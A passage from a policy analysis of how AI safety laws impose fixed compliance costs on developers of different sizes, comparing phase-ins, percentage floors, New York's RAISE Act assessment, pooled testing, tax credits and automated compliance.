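Another objection is that a company could divide its research among several legal entities, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to split one up would be obvious. They are probably right, but relabelling is harder to spot. A developer that spends $1.1 billion on research could describe $150 million of it as product engineering and fall below the threshold. As with a fixed minimum, though, the regulator can stop counting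 once it has found enough. It would easily find $1 billion of research spending at OpenAI, which spent $19 billion in 2025, so accounting disputes would be confined to companies near the threshold.

Some of those companies would also limit their spending to stay within the threshold. If the square-root relationship applied to the whole research budget, a developer that preferred to spend between $1 billion and about $1.3 billion would cut its budget to $1 billion to save $20 million. The top of that range is 30% above the threshold, compared with 90% for the compute threshold, because $20 million is a smaller share of $1 billion than of a $139 million run.

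Basing coverage on what a developer's models can do would be a more direct way to reach the capable developer with a small budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of this, partly because experts disagree about how to measure dangerous properties, and partly because a developer could avoid the rule by not looking for them. Avoidance is less of a problem for open-weight models, since anyone can download and test them, as the Firefox experiment shows. But if a capability test made the small developer subject to the $20 million minimum, it would again have to spend 10% of its budget on safety.

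## Ways to scale or share the fixed cost

A law could cover a small developer with a dangerous model without taking a tenth of its budget, but only if the required safety spending depends on the developer's size, someone else pays part of it, or the work gets cheaper.

### Duties that rise gradually

The most direct change is to start the duty at zero and let it grow with the developer. Let T be the budget at which the duty begins and U the budget at which it reaches the full amount F. Between the two, a developer with a budget of B owes

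F × (B − T) ÷ (U − T).

With F at $20 million, T at $100 million and U at $2 billion, each extra dollar of budget adds about one cent to the duty. The last column of the table shows what happens if the duty keeps rising at that rate above $2 billion.

| Developer's budget | Flat minimum | Phase-in that stops at $20 million | Phase-in without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million (small) | $20 million (10%) | $1.1 million (0.5%) | $1.1 million (0.5%) |
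| $1 billion | $20 million (2%) | $9.5 million (0.9%) | $9.5 million (0.9%) |
| $2 billion (medium) | $20 million (1%) | $20 million (1%) | $20 million (1%) |
| $20 billion (large) | $20 million (0.1%) | $20 million (0.1%) | $209 million (1.0%) |

If the duty stops at $20 million, the relative burden peaks at F ÷ U, or 1%, and no longer falls most heavily on the smallest covered developers. The barrier to entry also nearly disappears, because a newcomer owes little until it has grown. But the large developer still pays only 0.1%, and that share will keep shrinking. Removing the $20 million limit solves this but turns the rule into a percentage floor on everything above $100 million, so the auditor needs a budget figure for every covered developer.

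With the limit in place, the auditor needs that figure only for budgets between $100 million and $2 billion, and mistakes cost less. Misjudging a $1 billion budget by 10% changes the duty by about $1 million, whereas under a flat rule, a developer wrongly placed above the threshold owes $20 million. The gradual increase also removes most of the incentive for developers to bunch just below a threshold.

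A minimum that rises in steps is simpler still. A law could require $5 million from developers with budgets of at least $500 million, $10 million from those with at least $1 billion and $20 million from those with at least $2 billion. No developer would owe more than 1% of its budget, and the auditor would only have to know which band the developer was in. Each step does bring back a small jump in cost. The three state laws already have two steps, since they reserve the expensive duties for large frontier developers.

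Because an audit can't be divided, a legislature can reduce a small developer's costs by requiring audits less often. If an audit costs $3 million, a small developer that needs one every three years pays an average of $1 million a year. The drawback is that several generations of models could be released between audits.

The requirement can also phase in over time. Suppose a newly covered developer owes nothing in its first year, then $5 million, $10 million and $15 million, and the full $20 million from the fifth year on. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, the present value of the required spending falls from $200 million to about $158 million. The regulator only has to know when the developer first qualified, though it would have to treat affiliates as one developer. Otherwise, a developer could restart the phase-in by founding a new company.

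Every phase-in means less safety work at the companies it spares, even though a company's first frontier model is no safer than its fourth. If testing a model for biological risks costs $5 million, a requirement to spend $1.1 million won't cover it, however fair that amount is.

### The greater of a sum and a percentage

A second remedy keeps the fixed minimum and adds a percentage floor for developers that have outgrown it:

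S ≥ the greater of F and p × B.

The percentage requirement exceeds the fixed minimum when a developer's budget is above F ÷ p. With F at $20 million and p at 1%, that threshold is $2 billion, which is the medium developer's budget.

| Developer | Fixed sum | 1% of budget | Owes | Relative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 million | $2 million | $20 million | 10% |
| Medium | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | 1% |
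| Large | $20 million | $200 million | $200 million | 1% |
| Large, two years later | $20 million | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | 1% |

A 10% requirement keeps the burden from shrinking in relative terms as a developer grows, but it doesn't help small developers, which still owe 10%. It therefore needs a coverage threshold or a phase-in for the smallest developers.

The auditor needs to work out the research budget, which is hard to define, only for large developers. If a company's total yearly expenses are below $2 billion, its research budget must be too, unless a parent or partner supplies it with chips or staff free of charge. Without such free support, the auditor can read total expenses from one line of the accounts and then check only whether safety spending reaches $20 million.

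Even above $2 billion, a developer that spends enough on safety can avoid the dispute over which costs count as research. Anthropic's research budget for 2025 was between $4.1 billion and $12.65 billion, so a 1% floor would have required between $41 million and $127 million. If the company had shown $127 million of genuine safety spending, it would have met the floor whichever costs were counted. The dispute matters only for a developer whose safety spending falls between its lowest and highest possible floors.

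The fixed part of the rule is temporary for a developer that keeps growing. One that starts with $200 million and grows 2.5-fold a year passes $2 billion after two and a half years, and from then on a percentage floor applies instead.

EU law already uses this construction for fines. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a banned use of AI is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. If a spending rule copied that concession, so that every developer below F ÷ p owed the lower amount and every developer above it owed the higher one, all of them would owe p × B and the fixed sum would have no effect.

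### New York's assessment

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the Department of Financial Services charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the full cost of administering the law, both direct and indirect. The charge was a late addition that appeared in neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

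Pro rata means in proportion, but the act doesn't specify in proportion to what. It sets no formula or upper limit and leaves the details to the department's rulemaking. On 18 November 2026, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported that registration had opened and that large developers must pay assessments, but it gave no formula either.

Who bears the burden depends on the missing formula. Suppose the office costs $12 million a year and three developers pay for it. The smallest has a research budget of $300 million, like the company just above the revenue line in the earlier example.

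| Research budget | Equal shares | Share of budget | Shares by budget | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $4 million | 1.3% | $0.16 million | 0.05% |
| $2 billion | $4 million | 0.2% | $1.08 million | 0.05% |
| $20 billion | $4 million | 0.02% | $10.76 million | 0.05% |

If the assessment is split equally, it is another fixed cost, and the smallest payer's relative burden is 67 times the largest payer's. Splitting it by size would make it a flat percentage instead. The term "pro rata" fits a split by size better, and the same department already charges insurers largely in proportion to the premiums they collect, so a choice of equal shares would be surprising.

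Revenue would be the easiest measure of size, because the department already needs it to decide who is a large frontier developer. But the law counts affiliates' revenue, so if the assessment used the same figure, a laboratory inside a big advertising company would pay far more than an independent one with a larger AI budget.

The act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share. The office can also charge late payers a penalty equal to the amount owed. The statute sets a separate fine of $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosure statements, which Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes as a fine for unpaid fees. Vivek Mohan, a Gibson Dunn lawyer quoted in the article, expects the department to enforce the filing and fee rules vigorously.

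The assessment covers only the state's costs, which are probably small compared with the developers' own. Its formula matters mostly as a precedent, because a legislature could use it to fund audits or shared research.

### Small reactors and joint chemical registrations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges every large power reactor the same yearly fee, about $5 million in recent years, whatever its output. That fee would have been a heavy burden on the much smaller reactors that several companies were designing, so in 2016 the Commission adopted a sliding scale for them. The fee depends on the combined thermal power of the small reactors at a site. The operator pays a low minimum fee up to 250 megawatts, and the fee then rises linearly to the full amount at 2,000 megawatts.

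This is the phase-in formula with a small minimum added. It is easy to apply because each reactor's licence states its power. The Commission has to recover nearly all of its budget from fees, so other licence holders pay whatever small reactors save. AI has no measure as good as reactor power. Training compute comes closest, but developers can substitute other things for it.

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, companies share the cost of safety work. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it, and companies with the same substance register jointly. One company submits the hazard data for all of them, and the others pay part of the cost. Each pays only for the data that its tonnage requires. The shares must be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. If the companies can't agree on a formula, rules from 2016 make the shares equal, which is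 hardest on the smallest companies.

REACH has separate discounts for the government's fee. Under rules from 2013, companies that register jointly pay 25% less than those that register alone, and medium-sized, small and micro firms get reductions of 35%, 65% and 95%. The discounts for smaller firms give companies a reason to understate their size, so the European Chemicals Agency has to check it.

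Joint registration works because benzene from one factory is much the same as benzene from another. AI developers can share tests, but their models differ, so a test result for one model is little evidence about another.

### Pooled research and shared tests

Suppose a good set of tests for biological risks costs $6 million to build and $1 million to run on one developer's models. If ten developers each build and run their own set, they spend $70 million in total. If they build one set together and each run it on their own models, they spend $16 million. Split equally, this reduces the small developer's cost from $7 million to $1.6 million, or from 3.5% of its budget to 0.8%.

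Developers can save money by pooling anything that one company can use without leaving less for another, such as test questions, monitoring software and research findings. Each developer still has to pay to run the tests on its own models, protect its own weights and respond to its own incidents.

Each developer would rather let the others pay for shared research. If $1 million of shared research is worth $300,000 to each of ten developers, it is worth $3 million to them together, but any one that paid for it alone would lose $700,000. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million. OpenAI alone spent $7.81 billion on research and development the following year. Free riding would explain why the fund was so small, although the companies were also paying for their own safety teams.

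A fixed minimum can help here because it makes everyone contribute. If the law let each of the ten developers pay $5 million of its $20 million minimum into a common fund, the fund would receive $50 million a year. These payments are easy to confirm, and a developer couldn't relabel product work as a contribution. Equal contributions would still burden small developers most, which raises the same choice of formula as in New York. Alternatively, the state can pay, as in Britain, where the AI Security Institute has given away its testing software, Inspect, since 2024.

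Shared tests also have technical drawbacks. If every developer relies on the same tests, they all miss the same dangers, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. A pool would need to keep some tests secret from the companies that fund it, which they may not like.

### A tax credit for safety research

Taxpayers could also cover part of the cost. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers a tax credit worth 25% of their spending on qualifying research. To receive it, they would have to spend more than they did the previous year, publish their findings with redactions for security, and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

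The group cites OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. A developer that stopped spending on safety would at least lose the credit.

The value of the credit depends on whether it exempts income from tax or directly reduces the tax bill, which the proposal leaves open. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a hypothetical company that has $1 billion of income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The company could treat a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as tax-exempt income. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, this would save it $2.1 million, about 5% of the research spending. A true credit would cut its tax bill by the whole $10 million.

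Even a true tax credit would leave the burden as uneven as before. It would lower the small developer's cost from 10% of its budget to 7.5% and the large developer's from 0.1% to 0.075%. Companies that make a loss, including most startups and some of the largest developers, owe no tax for the credit to reduce. Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable or tradeable for these companies. Otherwise, it would help established, profitable developers most.

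The rule about the previous year is meant to reward new spending. But Haykel's example applies the 25% to the whole amount, so a developer that went from $39 million to $40 million would earn $10 million for spending $1 million more. One that went from $40 million to $39 million would get nothing. This also rewards careful timing. Compare two developers that each spent $40 million last year and will spend $141 million over the next three:

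| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a big project at once | $60 million | $40 million | $41 million | $25.3 million |
| Spreads the work out | $46 million | $47 million | $48 million | $35.3 million |

The first developer loses its credit in the second year because it did more in the first. Paying the credit only on the increase would cost the government much less, though a developer would still have some reason to keep its baseline low. The ordinary US research credit works similarly, covering only spending above a base amount.

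The rule also works poorly with a fixed minimum. A small developer that spends exactly the required $20 million every year would get the credit only once, because its spending wouldn't rise after the first year. A large developer qualifies easily. If its budget grew from $20 billion to $50 billion and its safety spending from $1 billion to $1.01 billion, safety's share would fall from 5% to 2%, but the developer would still collect about $250 million.

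Checking the spending also gets harder. The tax authorities would need reliable figures for two years, and the eight qualifying areas include data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", which could cover much ordinary product research. A developer would earn 25 cents for each dollar it relabeled as qualifying research. The duty to publish helps because outsiders can at least see what the money bought.

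A grant or voucher that pays for one specific fixed cost, such as the first audit, would help small developers more per dollar of public money.

### Compliance work done by AI

AI may lower some of these costs without any subsidy. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) note that companies are building agents to do a growing range of work on computers. Much of what AI safety laws require is work of that kind, such as running evaluations, searching a model for weaknesses, watching for security incidents, writing transparency reports, and following changes in the law. The cost of reaching a given level of safety should therefore fall as AI improves. O'Keefe and Frazier agree on this even though they place themselves on opposite sides of the general debate over how strictly to regulate AI.

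Automation probably won't reduce the fixed cost of safety to zero, because an agent can't guard a data centre, some tests need human testers by design, and software can't shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a developer may publish a model's weights.

A legislature that regulates today in the hope of cheaper compliance tomorrow is taking a risk, so O'Keefe and Frazier propose an *automatability trigger*, a clause that keeps a law dormant until compliance is cheap. Their example is a ban on exporting, without permission, the weights of certain models that would substantially help a novice to engineer a pathogen. The ban would cover only models trained with more than $10 million of computing. At present, finding out whether a model gives such help takes expert human testers, whom a small company may be unable to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary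 of Commerce determined that an automated system existed that

- can tell whether a model is covered, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives
- is available to every covered firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation
- produces a summary that a human can easily check.

The figures are placeholders, but they show how strong the effect could be. The small developer in an earlier example released ten models a year and spent $1 million on reports and evaluations for each, which took 5% of its budget. Ten evaluations at $10,000 each would take 0.05%. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that compute and revenue thresholds only ensure that rich companies bear the cost, while the trigger limits the cost for everyone. They would keep the thresholds as well.

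The main danger is that the law takes effect too late. If models become able to help with pathogens before anyone builds a cheap and accurate test for that ability, the law will not be in force when the public needs it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this, and say a trigger's appeal depends on whether a legislature worries more about acting too early or too late. For catastrophic risks, acting too late seems much worse.

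The accuracy condition alone could cause a long delay. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, a tester would need about 300 dangerous models, and the tool would have to catch every one. Nobody has such a collection, and building one would be hazardous. The tool is also hazardous because, as O'Keefe and Frazier warn, someone could use its verdicts to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens. A Secretary who disliked the law could also put off the determination.

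Automation also can lower the cost only when the minimum is a required task, such as an audit or report. If the rule instead requires a developer to spend a set amount, such as $20 million, the developer must still spend that amount however much of the work it automates.

### The remedies side by side

Only the phase-in without a limit eases all three problems, and it needs a budget figure for every covered developer.

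| Remedy | Burden on small developers | Entry barrier | Shrinking weight for the largest | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-in by size, up to $20 million | Much lower | Much lower | No help | Needs budgets in the middle range |
| Phase-in by size, no limit | Much lower | Much lower | Solved | Hard: needs every covered budget |
| Phase-in over time | Lower for a few years | Somewhat lower | No help | Easy |
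| Greater of $20 million and 1% | No help | No help | Solved | Hard for large developers only |
| Oversight charge shared by size | Lower, for that charge only | Slightly lower | No help unless the office's costs keep pace with budgets | Fairly easy if based on revenue |
| Pooled research and tests | Lower for work that developers can share | Somewhat lower | No help if contributions are equal | Easy for cash payments |
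| 25% tax credit | A quarter lower at best | Somewhat lower if refundable | No help | Hard: needs two years of safety spending |
| Compliance work done by AI | Much lower for tasks, unchanged for a dollar minimum | The same | No help | Easy once a regulator has approved a tool |
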